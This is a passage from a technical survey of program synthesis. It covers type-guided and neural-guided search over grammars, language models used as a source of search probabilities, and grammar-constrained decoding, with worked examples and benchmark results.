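| Random choices, no training | 14% | 33% |
| Network without types | 13% | 37% |
| Larger network without types | 12% | 38% |
| Network with types | 22% | 48% |

The comparison with the larger network is meant to show that the gain does not come merely from having more parameters. But the dataset had only 259 tasks, about 78 of them for testing, so the 11-point gain at 100 samples amounts to eight or nine tasks. Without types, the network was barely better than random choice, which suggests that it had too little data to learn much. Most of the gain came from programs with two nodes. On programs with three nodes, the typed network solved 34% of tasks, compared with 31% for random choice.

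In that experiment, the network could still choose an ill-typed rule. Grouwstra also tried a hard filter, which gave zero probability to any choice that made the program fail to compile, and found no significant improvement. However, a fault in the type checker made it reject some valid partial programs whose types were still ambiguous. Grouwstra considers it promising that the filtered network did as well as the ordinary one despite this fault. It is equally possible that the filter was of little use on such short programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether enforcing types helps a network.

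### Pushing examples into the holes

A type such as `list → list` constrains a hole only loosely. Input-output examples are more specific, but a synthesiser can normally test only a finished program against them. Two systems from 2015 use the examples before the program is finished, by working out what they imply for each hole.

Myth, which Osera presents in the dissertation *Program Synthesis with Types*, writes recursive functions. Suppose the task is to repeat every element of a list, with three examples:

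```
[]     → []
[4]    → [4, 4]
[7, 4] → [7, 7, 4, 4]
```

A search in the style of Myth can proceed as follows:

1. It splits the problem according to whether the input is empty. The only example with an empty input returns `[]`, which settles that case.
2. A non-empty input has a first element h and a remainder t. Both remaining outputs are non-empty too, so the answer can have the form "an integer, followed by a list", with a hole for each.
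3. The integer must be 4 when h is 4 and 7 when h is 7, so h fits.
4. The list must be [4] in one example and [7, 4, 4] in the other. Both start with h again, so the same step adds a second h.
5. What remains must be [] when t is [], and [4, 4] when t is [4]. The function's own examples already give these answers, so a recursive call on t fits.

The resulting function returns `[]` for an empty list. For a list with head `h` and tail `t`, it returns `h` twice, followed by the result of applying the function to `t`. At each step, the type determined which forms were possible, and the examples eliminated most of them. Osera and Zdancewic, who developed the method, reported that their prototype solved more than 40 benchmark problems and matched or beat earlier tools in either speed or the size of the programs it could write.

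λ², which Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2015) present in *Synthesizing Data Structure Transformations from Input-Output Examples*, works with library functions such as `map`. It first infers a type from the examples and proposes only skeletons that fit it. A task that turns a list into a single number, for instance, rules out three of its seven skeletons at once. It then derives examples for the holes. If [1, 2] should become [3, 4] and the skeleton is `map ? x`, the unknown function must turn 1 into 3 and 2 into 4, which is a much smaller problem. If [1, 1] should become [2, 3], the skeleton is impossible, because no function returns both 2 and 3 for the input 1. λ² can therefore discard it without trying any function in the hole.

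These deductions depend on handwritten rules for each library function. λ² generally has no such rules for functions that the user adds, so it falls back on enumeration for them.

Feser and colleagues tested λ² on over 40 tasks with lists, trees and nested structures. It solved all of them, with a median time of 0.43 seconds, and took less than a minute on 88%. Without types in the step that proposes skeletons, it failed to finish more than 60% of the tasks within ten minutes. This comparison is much better evidence for the value of types than a count of programs, because it measures their effect on a complete system. The benchmarks probably favour types, though, because lists, trees and lists of lists give them more to distinguish than a language of decimal numbers would.

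The benchmarks of Myth and λ² barely overlap, so the two are hard to compare. *Program Synthesis Using Example Propagation* (Mulleners, 2022) describes Scrybe, a later tool that also pushes examples into partial programs and solves most of the tasks from both benchmark sets.

### Refinement types

More precise types can narrow the search further. A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type, for example that a list has length n or is in ascending order. If the goal type is a list in ascending order, `sort x` would be acceptable but `reverse x` would not. *Example-directed synthesis* (Frankle, Osera and colleagues, 2016) shows that input-output examples can also be interpreted as refinement types.

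Synquid, the system in *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama, 2015), uses such types as its whole specification. The following type describes a function that makes a list of n copies of x:

```
replicate :: n:Nat → x:α → {List α | len ν = n}
```

`Nat` is the type of integers from 0 upwards, α can be any type, and ν stands for the returned value, so the last part means "a list whose length is n". Synquid builds the function as follows:

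1. It tries the empty list, `Nil`, which has length 0 and so fits only if n is 0. Instead of discarding this candidate, Synquid looks for the weakest condition that makes it correct, finds n ≤ 0 and turns it into an `if`.
2. In the other branch n is positive, and Synquid eventually tries a recursive call. To guarantee that the recursion ends, the call's first argument must be at least 0 and less than n. This rules out `n` and `n + 1` immediately, before the rest of the branch exists, and `n − 1` fits.
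3. The finished branch is x followed by `replicate (n − 1) x`.

Every element of the list must equal x, although this requirement isn't written explicitly in the type. The function has to work for every type α, and x is the only value of type α available to it.

Polikarpova and colleagues tested Synquid on 64 problems. It wrote five sorting algorithms and several operations on self-balancing search trees, which earlier synthesisers had not managed, and proved that each program met its type. It took 0.05 seconds to write a program that repeats every element of a list. When the researchers switched off the part that passes conditions down from a function call to its arguments, Synquid ran out of memory or exceeded the two-minute limit on the same task. The choice of problems favoured Synquid somewhat, since those from earlier papers had to be expressible in its logic.

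Writing the types can be as much work as writing the program. For a function that repeats every element of a list, the specification had 7 syntax tree nodes and the program had 16. For one of the rotations that keep a search tree balanced, the specification had 107 nodes and the program had 91. Polikarpova and colleagues argue that their specifications are usually more concise than a set of examples, which is plausible for short list functions. Grouwstra objects that someone who has to write such a detailed type might as well write the program, and the node counts for the tree rotations support that.

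## How does a neural network guide the search through well-typed programs?

The toy language has more than 23 million well-typed list programs up to depth 5. Its types don't determine which to try first, but a neural network can be used to order them.

In the usual design, the network takes the specification, typically a few input-output examples, and assigns a probability to every rule of the typed grammar. An ordinary search algorithm then generates programs from the grammar, runs each one on the examples and stops at the first that passes. The network runs only once per task, which takes very little time compared with the search, whereas Parisotto and colleagues' tree generator runs its network at every expansion.

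A poor prediction slows the search but cannot make it return an invalid program, because the grammar generates only well-typed programs and the search tests each candidate before returning it. If every rule keeps some probability and the search eventually covers the whole grammar, it will still reach the right program. In practice, searches have time limits, so a long delay can still mean failure.

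### Probabilities on grammar rules

A probabilistic grammar (PCFG) is a grammar whose rules carry probabilities, which add up to 1 for each symbol. Suppose a network has read some examples and produced these numbers for the toy language:

```
L → x           0.40      I → 1          0.60
L → sort L      0.30      I → 0          0.10
L → take I L    0.25      I → head L     0.10
L → reverse L   0.05      I → sum L      0.10
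                          I → add I I    0.10
```

The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its rules. For `take 1 (sort x)` that is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.018. These are the most likely list programs:

| Program | Probability |
|---|---|
| `x` | 0.400 |
| `sort x` | 0.120 |
| `take 1 x` | 0.060 |
| `sort (sort x)` | 0.036 |
| `reverse x` | 0.020 |
| `take 1 (sort x)` | 0.018 |
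| `sort (take 1 x)` | 0.018 |

A search in this order reaches `take 1 (sort x)` within seven tries, while a search by increasing depth may need 51.

*DeepCoder* used a simpler prediction, one probability for each function in the language. Its training data came from enumerating programs and discarding those with an obvious flaw, such as having a shorter equivalent.

### The expected cost of a search

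In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, Fijalkow and colleagues compare search methods by their loss, the average number of programs a method tries before it finds the right one. They calculate this average by assuming that the network's probabilities are accurate, meaning that a program with probability 0.12 is the right one 12% of the time.

Their example is a grammar with two rules:

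```
S → f(S)   1/2
S → x      1/2
```

It generates `x`, `f(x)`, `f(f(x))` and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Three ways of searching it have very different losses:

- **Enumeration in order of probability** tries `x` first, `f(x)` second and so on. Its loss is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + ..., which adds up to 2.
- **Plain sampling** draws programs at random from the grammar. A program with probability p takes 1/p draws on average, so it adds p × 1/p = 1 to the loss. There are infinitely many programs, so the loss is infinite.
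- **Square-root sampling** draws each program with a probability proportional to √p. The square roots add up to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so a program takes 2.41/√p draws on average and adds 2.41 × √p to the loss. The total is 2.41², or about 5.83.

Enumerating in order of probability is optimal because any other order can be improved. Suppose a search tries a program with probability p at position i and a more likely one, with probability q, at a later position j. Swapping them lowers the loss by (j − i)(q − p). Trying a program twice only raises the loss, so the best search tries each program once, from most to least likely.

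Plain sampling does badly because it keeps drawing the same likely programs. With the toy probabilities, 40% of its draws would be `x`. If there are N programs and all have nonzero probability, each adds exactly 1 to the loss, for a total of N. Drawing programs uniformly at random has the same loss, so by this measure the network doesn't help plain sampling. But this average mostly reflects unlikely programs. A sampler still finds likely programs quickly, which is why drawing 100 samples per task worked well for Parisotto and colleagues.

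Fijalkow and colleagues prove that square-root sampling has the lowest loss of any sampling method when the square roots have a finite sum. Otherwise, every sampling method has infinite loss. The square roots of the toy probabilities above have an infinite sum unless the search has a depth limit. A square-root sampler is easy to build because it needs only a new set of rule probabilities, and it uses almost no memory because it doesn't record past draws.

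All these results assume the network's predictions are correct. An optimal search that follows bad predictions can be slower than one that uses no predictions.

### Searching in order of probability

DeepCoder only approximates this order. It ranks the rules for each symbol by predicted probability, searches all programs that use only the top k rules, and repeats with a larger k if it finds nothing. In the toy grammar, k = 2 allows only `x` and `sort` for lists, so the search cannot reach `take 1 (sort x)` until k = 3. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the method's performance depends heavily on the sequence of k values, which is very hard to choose.

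A\* search generates programs in exact order of decreasing probability. It keeps unfinished programs in a single queue and always expands the one whose best completion has the highest probability. For example, the best completion of `take ?int ?list` is `take 1 x`, which has probability 0.06, so the unfinished program has priority 0.06. The queue grows very large, and because A\* builds programs from the top of the tree down, it has to run each finished program from scratch.

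Heap Search, Fijalkow and colleagues' own algorithm, produces the same order from the bottom up. It keeps a separate queue for each grammar symbol:

1. The queue for L starts with the most likely program for each rule: `x`, `sort x`, `take 1 x` and `reverse x`.
2. The algorithm removes the most likely program, `x`, and outputs it. The program has no arguments, so nothing replaces it.
3. It outputs `sort x`, then replaces the argument `x` with the next most likely list program. The result, `sort (sort x)`, goes into the queue.
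4. It outputs `take 1 x` and adds two programs, each with one argument replaced by the next most likely choice: `take 0 x` and `take 1 (sort x)`.

The algorithm stores the order of programs for each symbol, so it never has to work out twice which program comes after `x`. It can also store the output of every smaller program and reuse it when that program becomes part of a larger one.

Fijalkow and colleagues tested the methods on 137 list-processing tasks from the DreamCoder dataset, with a limit of 100 seconds and a million programs per task. Heap Search solved 97 tasks and A\* solved 85. Both try the same programs in the same order, so Heap Search's advantage comes entirely from speed. It generated about 38,700 programs per second, while A\* generated about 6,100. A third method, which repeatedly searches all programs above a falling probability threshold, solved 83 tasks in half the time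 A\* took. Square-root sampling did only slightly worse than A\*, even though it can draw the same program many times. The researchers rewrote every method in the same Python codebase, which makes the comparison fairly reliable.

They also showed that Heap Search solves tasks much faster as the network's predictions improve. However, they trained the network on solutions to the same tasks, so this result shows that the search uses accurate predictions well, but doesn't show that a network can make such predictions for new tasks.

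Heap Search can also run without a network. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses it to infer hidden logical rules from labelled examples, giving every grammar rule equal probability.

### Running small programs first

Another advantage of bottom-up search is that every piece is a complete program, so the search can run it immediately. If two pieces give the same outputs on all the examples, the search keeps only one, because swapping one for the other inside a larger program would not change its result on those examples.

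In the toy language, the 51 list programs up to depth 3 have only 11 different outputs on the input [3, 1, 2], and the 3,979 programs up to depth 4 have only 13, leaving aside those that take the head of an empty list. Merging by output removes duplicates such as `sort (sort x)`, but it can also merge programs that differ on other inputs, such as `sort x` and `reverse x` when the only example input is [3, 2, 1]. The search then keeps only the one it built first.

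*CrossBeam* gives a neural network a larger part in this kind of search. In *CrossBeam* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2022), the network runs throughout the search and chooses which existing pieces to combine. For each operation in the language, such as `take`, it works as follows:

1. The network reads the examples, the operation and all the values that the search has computed so far.
2. It scores those values as possible arguments, and the software excludes any of the wrong type.
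3. The search draws several argument lists, runs the operation on each and keeps the results that are new.

Shi and colleagues trained the network on its own searches, so it learned to continue from the situations its earlier choices created, including bad ones.

Shi and colleagues compared CrossBeam with BUSTLE, an earlier bottom-up search whose network only scores how useful each value is likely to be. When both could try 50,000 candidate programs per string task, BUSTLE solved 59 tasks and CrossBeam about 95, or 62% more. CrossBeam matched BUSTLE's total with about a twentieth of the candidates, but running a network so often is slow, and CrossBeam did not quite beat BUSTLE when both had the same amount of time. They point out that BUSTLE was written in optimised Java and CrossBeam in Python.

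CrossBeam's results on logic programs are more convincing because every method had the same 30-second limit. CrossBeam solved nearly all randomly generated tasks up to size 16 and more than half at size 19. The other methods, which included two established logic-programming systems, solved none of size 13 or larger. On 30 handwritten arithmetic relations, CrossBeam solved 93% and the two established systems each solved 60%.

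CrossBeam gives up the guarantee that the search eventually reaches every program, because its network selects what to build and may never select a necessary piece.

### Pruning with bounds

The search often has to score programs as well as test them, because many programs can fit the same examples. Flash Fill and similar tools use a ranking function to favour those likely to work on new inputs. For instance, a program that takes the first letter of a name should rank above one that takes the fourth letter from the end, even if both pass because every example name has four letters.

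*Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the best score that each branch of a search could reach. The search works backwards from the examples, as λ² does, so every program it returns satisfies them. It uses branch and bound, which skips branches whose predicted best score is too low. On real string tasks with a single example, it found the intended program 68% of the time. Earlier neural methods found it 24–36% of the time and took about four times as long. The search was as accurate as PROSE, the framework it was built on, and up to 12 times faster. But the network's predictions are estimates, so the search can skip the branch that contains the best program.

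In some tasks no program is perfect. For example, biologists label each frame of a video of two mice to mark when one sniffs the other, and no simple program will agree with every label. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) presents NEAR, a method for such cases. It fills the holes of a partial program with small neural networks and trains them on the data. The networks are more flexible than any expression in the DSL, so their error should be a lower bound on the error of every completion of the program. If the search has already found a complete program with a lower error than that bound, it can discard the partial program and all its completions.

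This bound is guaranteed only if the networks are large enough to imitate every program in the language and training finds their best possible parameters, as Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024) point out in *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*. Neither condition usually holds. Earlier bounds also become invalid if the labels change during training, as they do when *Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders* (2021) applies NEAR.

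Mell and colleagues replace the networks with abstract interpretation, which runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. Suppose the mice are 101 units apart in one frame, labelled "not sniffing", and 65 apart in the next, labelled "sniffing". The partial program predicts sniffing whenever the distance is at most θ, for an unknown θ between 0 and 100:

1. If θ is between 0 and 50, the program always gets the first frame right and the second wrong, so its accuracy is exactly 1/2.
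2. If θ is between 50 and 100, the first frame is right and the second may be, so the accuracy is between 1/2 and 1. This range is more promising, so the search splits it.
3. For θ between 50 and 75, the accuracy is still between 1/2 and 1. For θ between 75 and 100, it is exactly 1.

No program can do better than 1, so the search stops without testing any value of θ. Any program the method returns is provably the best in the search space on the given data, up to a chosen tolerance.

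Mell and colleagues measured their method by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. On the sniffing task, it took ten minutes to find a program with a score of 0.53 and prove that none did better. A breadth-first search, which ignores the bounds, had reached 0.50 by then and could not rule out a perfect score. After ten minutes on each of 17 video-query tasks, the new method's program scored higher on nine, the same on six and lower on two. It proved its program optimal on only three of the 17. The researchers also limited program size, which ruled out any if-then expression on the mouse tasks. They did not run NEAR on the same tasks, so it is unclear which method finds good programs faster.

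### Language models as a source of probabilities

The networks described so far need training on many tasks in the language they search. A large language model has learned a lot about programming in general, but its training data may not have included a particular DSL. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model's attempts at a task as evidence about which rules the task needs.

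One system gives a language model the grammar and the examples and asks for 100 programs. It counts how often each rule appears in them, adds 1 to each count, and turns the results into probabilities. It also counts operations in answers that break the grammar, because their names are still informative. Suppose the answers use `sort` 12 times, `x` 10 times, `take` 8 times and `reverse` never. Then `sort` gets a probability of 13/34, or 38%, and `reverse` still gets 1/34, or 3%. The system then runs a bottom-up search in order of probability.

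The search has to use such a simple summary of the model's answers because merging programs with equal outputs works only if a piece of a program has the same probability wherever it appears. A language model's own predictions don't meet this condition because they depend on all the preceding text.

Barke and colleagues tested HYSYNTH on a total of 299 grid puzzles, string tasks and tensor tasks (operations on multi-dimensional arrays of numbers). With GPT-4o as the model, HYSYNTH solved 58%. The same search without guidance solved 40%, and GPT-4o's own programs solved 2%. The model's answers also supplied the unusual constants that some tensor tasks need, which users of an earlier tool had to provide themselves.

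The 2% probably understates what the model can do alone. Barke and colleagues reported that GPT-4o solved none of the 70 string tasks. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) rechecked the GPT-4o programs they had released and found working ones for 22 tasks, or 12 if the programs also had to follow the grammar. Guided search still did much better, solving 48 in the *Narcissus* rerun.

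Counting rules also discards their positions in the program. `take 1 (sort x)` and `sort (take 1 x)` use the same four rules, so they have the same probability, although on [3, 1, 2] the first returns [1] and the second returns [3]. Narcissus keeps the model's proposed programs as trees. When it fills a hole, it favours the rules that come next in proposals with the same path down to that hole. It also rewards fragments that recur across proposals, and programs of about the same size as the proposals. It gives every rule a minimum score so that no part of the language becomes unreachable.

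The table shows the share of tasks solved with the better of two search algorithms. Each guided search had a limit of a million programs or 300 seconds per task.

| Tasks | Model alone, valid programs | Unguided search | Rule counts | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 17% | 13% | 69% | 73% |
| Bit-vectors | 1% | 51% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepCoder lists | 4% | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| ARC grid puzzles | 13% | 4% | 12% | 40% |

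(For strings and bit-vectors, the unguided search could also use fragments from the model's programs.)

On bit-vector tasks, which manipulate individual binary digits, guiding the search by rule counts did far worse than using no guidance. The model's proposals were poor, and the rules they left out were given such low priority that the search reached its limit before trying them. Barke and colleagues had warned that misleading proposals could make guided search slower than unguided search.

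Asking the model to correct its own programs helped much less than searching. On 160 grid puzzles, three rounds of feedback raised the number of solved tasks from 7 to 8, while Narcissus solved about 21 using the same model's proposals. These experiments used GPT-4o and small or inexpensive models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably solve more tasks without search, and the results don't show how much search would help them.

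*Guided Tensor Lifting* (2025) turns a model's guesses into a probabilistic grammar of program templates. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes only the initial set of programs, in a fixed DSL. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines them, and the DSL's format ensures that no change can break a program's structure or cause a runtime error.

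The language model can also stay involved throughout the search. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that with a single attempt per ARC puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 20.75% and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. Sampling many programs and having the model refine them raised success rates greatly, but the gains typically grew only logarithmically with computation, so each further improvement of the same size required multiplying the amount of computation again.

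## How can a language model that writes text be held to a grammar?

HYSYNTH and Narcissus let a language model write freely and then use its programs as hints for a search. Constrained decoding instead applies the grammar while the model is writing. Bunel and colleagues did this for Karel, which has so few tokens that their software could check all of them at every step. Modern language models often have more than 100,000 tokens, and these don't match the symbols of a programming language one to one.

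### The prefix language

Let L be the set of valid programs. The prefix language of L contains every string that some continuation turns into a valid program:

```
prefixes(L) = { p : p followed by s is in L, for some string s }
```

The continuation s can be empty, so the prefix language also contains every finished program. Under the one-line toy grammar, it contains `take (so`, because `take (sort x) x` parses. (The types are wrong, but this grammar ignores types.) It does not contain `take )`, because no program starts that way.

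Constrained decoding ensures that the model's text is always the beginning of a program that the grammar allows, or a complete one. Before each token is sampled, a checker finds the tokens that would keep this true, and it allows the end marker only if the program is already complete. The software gives all other tokens zero probability, as in Bunel and colleagues' system, and scales up the probabilities of the allowed ones so that they sum to one.

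Suppose the text so far is `take` and the model gives `1` a probability of 60%, an opening parenthesis 25%, `x` 10% and a closing parenthesis 5%. The checker blocks the closing parenthesis, and dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.95, gives 63%, 26% and 11%.

An induction like the one for trees proves that the model can output only valid programs. The empty text is in the prefix language, every step keeps the text there, and the model can stop only at a complete program. The checker also never blocks a valid program, since every beginning of a valid program is in the prefix language. If the vocabulary includes every individual character, the model cannot get stuck, because any text in the prefix language can be extended to a complete program and the model can write the rest one character at a time.

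### Why a parser is not enough

A parser is closer to being a checker than a compiler is, because many parsers read a program from left to right and can report an error at the first symbol that cannot continue any valid program.

Holding a model to a grammar is difficult because its tokens don't always match the terminals that a parser reads. Terminals are the smallest units of the grammar, such as names, numbers and brackets, and a program called a lexer forms them by grouping characters. A model might write `reverse` as two tokens, `re` and `verse`, and after `re` the lexer has no complete terminal to pass to the parser. A single token might also contain two terminals, as `))` does. The lexer may also need the next character to tell whether a terminal is finished, because `1` could be a complete number or the start of `12`.

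Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe this token misalignment as the main source of complexity in such checkers.

### Synchromesh

*Synchromesh* (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022) presented an early solution for DSLs. Its central part is a completion engine, a procedure that takes a partial program made of whole terminals and returns a pattern describing every terminal that may come next. To test a string, the software removes whole terminals from the front and consults the engine after each one. If an incomplete piece remains at the end, the software checks whether it could be the start of a terminal that fits the pattern. For `take (so`, it removes `take` and the parenthesis, and the remaining `so` could be the start of `sort`. For `take (sa`, no terminal that fits the pattern starts with `sa`, so the string is outside the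 prefix language. Because the engine works only with whole terminals, its designer can ignore the model's tokens.

The engines enforce more than a grammar. In one example, GPT-3 had to join a table of flights to a table of airports in SQL, the standard language for database queries, and it swapped the two tables' column names. The SQL engine checks names against the user's database, so once the model has written the name of the flights table and a dot, the engine allows only that table's columns. SQL also lets a query use a short name for a table before defining it, and the engine requires the definition later in the query.

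Poesia and colleagues tested three languages: SQL, Vega-Lite for charts and SMCalFlow for calendar requests. The table shows results for Codex, a version of GPT-3 with more code in its training data. A program counts as valid if it parses, type-checks and runs. It counts as correct if it returns the right query result (SQL) or matches the reference program (Vega-Lite and SMCalFlow).

| | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained |
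|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 73% | 85% | 56% | 61% |
| Vega-Lite | 87% | 99% | 39% | 40% |
| SMCalFlow | 79% | 97% | 45% | 46% |

The constraints removed nearly all invalid programs in two of the languages but made few additional programs correct. In SQL, 15% of queries were still invalid, presumably because the engine's rules don't cover everything that can make a query fail. On SMCalFlow, choosing better examples for the prompt helped much more, raising the share of correct programs from 45% to 63% without any constraints.

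A program can follow the grammar and still not do what the user asked. In one example, a user asked for a separate scatter plot for each country or region of origin in a dataset of cars. Without constraints, GPT-3 chose the chart type "scatterplot", which doesn't exist in Vega-Lite. With constraints, it chose the valid type "point", but it still drew a single chart and coloured the points by origin.

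With constraints, the model needed fewer attempts to produce a valid program. Without them, Codex needed three samples per task to have an 85% chance of at least one valid SQL query. In the other two languages, five samples gave less than a 93% chance. The constraints added an average of 8% to GPT-3's generation time. The researchers didn't need access to the model's weights, because OpenAI's interface let them adjust the scores of individual tokens.

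### Checking every token or only the one drawn

Synchromesh's basic algorithm tests every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama-3 has 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,000, so this can take longer than running the model. A simple way to speed it up is to skip every token that starts with a string the checker has already rejected.

In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), the software draws a token first and then checks only that one. If the token is illegal, it draws again. Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, and let Z be the total probability of all legal tokens. The chance that the first draw is illegal is 1 − Z, so the chance of ending up with a legal token t is

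```
p(t) + (1 − Z) p(t) + (1 − Z)² p(t) + ... = p(t) / Z
```

Blocking all the illegal tokens gives exactly this probability. The average number of draws is 1/Z, which is about 1.05 in the `take` example, where Z is 0.95. If the legal tokens had a total probability of only 1%, the software would need 100 draws on average. Lipkin and colleagues therefore remove each rejected token so that the software never draws it twice. This doesn't change the proportions among the legal tokens, and the software never checks more tokens than the vocabulary contains.

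The method becomes faster as models improve, because a better model proposes fewer illegal tokens. It also works with any yes-or-no check, including a type checker, whereas the fastest ways of checking the whole vocabulary rely on the structure of a grammar. Both approaches draw from the same distribution at each step, so both can distort the probabilities of whole programs by enforcing the rule one token at a time.

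### GreatGramma's two phases

Park and colleagues' own checker, GreatGramma, makes it cheap to test the whole vocabulary by doing most of the work in advance. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, explain it with a small grammar for sums, in which N is any whole number:

```
E ::= A | A + E
A ::= N | ( E )
```

The grammar allows `1`, `1+2` and `(1+2)+3`. After `1`, the model may write `+` but not `)`, because there is no open parenthesis to close. After `(1`, it may write `)`. Both texts end in `1`, so the checker has to keep track of the open parentheses. A parser does this with a stack, a list that gains an entry for each opening parenthesis and loses one for each closing parenthesis.

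The first phase runs before the model writes anything. The lexer has a limited number of states, such as "in the middle of a number". For each pair of lexer state and model token, GreatGramma records the terminals that the token would complete, followed by one terminal that could come next. This gives the parser a short sequence of terminals to test. The table shows some of these sequences for text that ends in the middle of a number.

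| Next token | Terminals | After `1` | After `(1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | N | allowed | allowed |
| `+` | N + | allowed | allowed |
| `(` | N ( | blocked | blocked |
| `)` | N ) | blocked | allowed |
| `)+` | N ) + | blocked | allowed |

The token `2` only extends the number, so it completes no terminal, and the next terminal will be N. The token `)+` completes both the number and the parenthesis. Misalignment is no longer a problem because the table has translated every token into terminals.

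GreatGramma also sorts the sequences in advance. In this example, `N +` is legal whatever the stack contains, and `N (` is never legal because only an operator or a closing parenthesis can follow a number. Only sequences such as `N )` depend on the stack.

The second phase runs at every step as the model writes. The checker starts with the tokens whose sequences are always legal, tests the stack-dependent sequences against the current stack, and adds the tokens whose sequences pass. Many tokens share a sequence, as `2` and `12` do here, so the checker runs far fewer tests than there are tokens.

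Park and colleagues compared GreatGramma with two other tools on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. These are the times for Python with Llama-3's vocabulary:

| Tool | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 4.9 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| SynCode | 2,789 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| GreatGramma | 171 seconds | 0.030 seconds |

Outlines tests each token as the model writes, which makes it too slow to use with a grammar of this size. SynCode is fast enough during writing, but it needs 46 minutes to prepare. The preparation time matters in program synthesis because each task may come with its own grammar.

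In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reduce the work to a single check per step. They prove that for any token, a machine with a fixed number of states can read the stack and determine whether the token is legal. In the grammar for sums, `)` needs one open parenthesis and a token `))` needs two, and a single machine can test for both in one pass. They merge the machines for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once and returns a list of legal tokens. The method finds the legal tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier tools on programming-language grammars, and generation runs almost as fast as without constraints. Preparation can take a long time for a complex grammar, so Li and colleagues suggest that model developers do it once and share the results.

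### Errors in checkers and a machine-checked proof

The guarantee of valid output depends on the checker being correct, and optimised checkers have had serious errors. In the 2025 tests by Park and colleagues, SynCode blocked valid tokens in the Go grammar, possibly because it looks ahead only a fixed number of terminals. Li and colleagues add that this fixed lookahead also lets some invalid tokens through. XGrammar failed to process the Java grammar in the 2025 tests, and it crashed or ran forever on the other two grammars. GreatGramma also has a known limitation. Its lexer always takes the longest possible terminal, so it reads the end of the Java type `List<List<T>>` as the shift operator `>>` instead of two closing brackets. The Java grammar in the tests left out such types.

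Bhat and colleagues, including two of GreatGramma's designers, proved the algorithm correct in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. The proof shows that the checker is sound and complete. After any text in the prefix language, it allows a token exactly when some continuation completes the program, and allows the end marker exactly when the text is already complete. They say this is the first such proof for a constrained decoding algorithm that extends from the model's tokens to the grammar.

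The work exposed a bug in the published algorithm. Suppose a language has a terminal made of any number of `ab` pairs followed by an `a`, such as `a`, `aba` or `ababa`. The lexer begins in a start state, moves to a second state when it reads `a`, and returns to the start state when it reads `b`. The published version allowed the end marker in the start state so that the model could produce an empty text. But the lexer is also in that state after `ab`, so the model could stop in the middle of a terminal. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a state that the lexer occupies only before it reads the first character.

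The proof's most restrictive assumption is that the language has a whitespace character that ends whatever terminal comes before it, never occurs inside another terminal and is one the parser ignores. GreatGramma needs this because it looks only one terminal ahead and assumes that any terminals can follow that one. In a language with both `+` and `++`, for instance, the lexer reads two plus signs in a row as `++`, so it can produce two separate `+` terminals only if something comes between them. The newline meets the condition in JSON, a common text format for data, and Bhat and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of JSON.

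Python and YAML may not meet the condition, because line breaks and indentation have meaning in them. The proof may therefore not cover Python, one of the three languages in GreatGramma's original speed tests.

The proof also takes the lexer and parser as given, so if someone makes a mistake when turning a language's grammar into these, the checker will enforce the wrong rules. The theorem covers a Lean version of the checker, with a preparation step that Bhat and colleagues designed for clarity instead of speed. It doesn't cover the 900 lines of Python that Park and colleagues timed.

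### Models that don't write from left to right

All these checkers assume that the text so far is an unbroken beginning of a program. Diffusion language models instead start with a fixed number of blanks. At each step, they predict a token for every blank at once and fill in a few, in any order. The unfinished text has gaps, so a left-to-right parser cannot read it.

One earlier method checks whether any text could fill the gaps, but it ignores their length. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from C, where a `for` statement needs two semicolons between its parentheses. If a model writes both parentheses with a single blank between them, it can no longer finish the program, but the earlier method accepts the partial program.

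Their own method, LAVE, uses the model's predictions for the blanks:

1. The model proposes a token for one of the blanks.
2. The software takes the text up to the last filled position and fills its gaps in ten different ways, drawing tokens from the model's predictions.
3. An ordinary parser tests each of the ten versions. If at least one is in the prefix language, the software accepts the proposed token. Otherwise the model proposes another.
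4. After five rejections in a row, the software replaces the beginning of the text with the last version that passed.

If any of the ten attempts to fill the blanks passes, the text can still become a valid program, so the check is sound. It isn't complete, because all ten can fail even when a valid filling exists. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues blanked out about a fifth of the tokens in the beginnings of correct C++ programs. Ten attempts found a valid filling in 98.1% of cases for one model and 97.3% for another. The early steps of real generation leave more blanks, which probably makes valid fillings harder to find.

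LAVE was tested on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows results for 164 C++ problems, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Valid syntax, unconstrained | Valid syntax, LAVE | Passes tests, unconstrained | Passes tests, LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 74.2% | 90.9% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 78.2% | 91.3% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Dream-7B | 76.2% | 96.0% | 25.6% | 33.5% |
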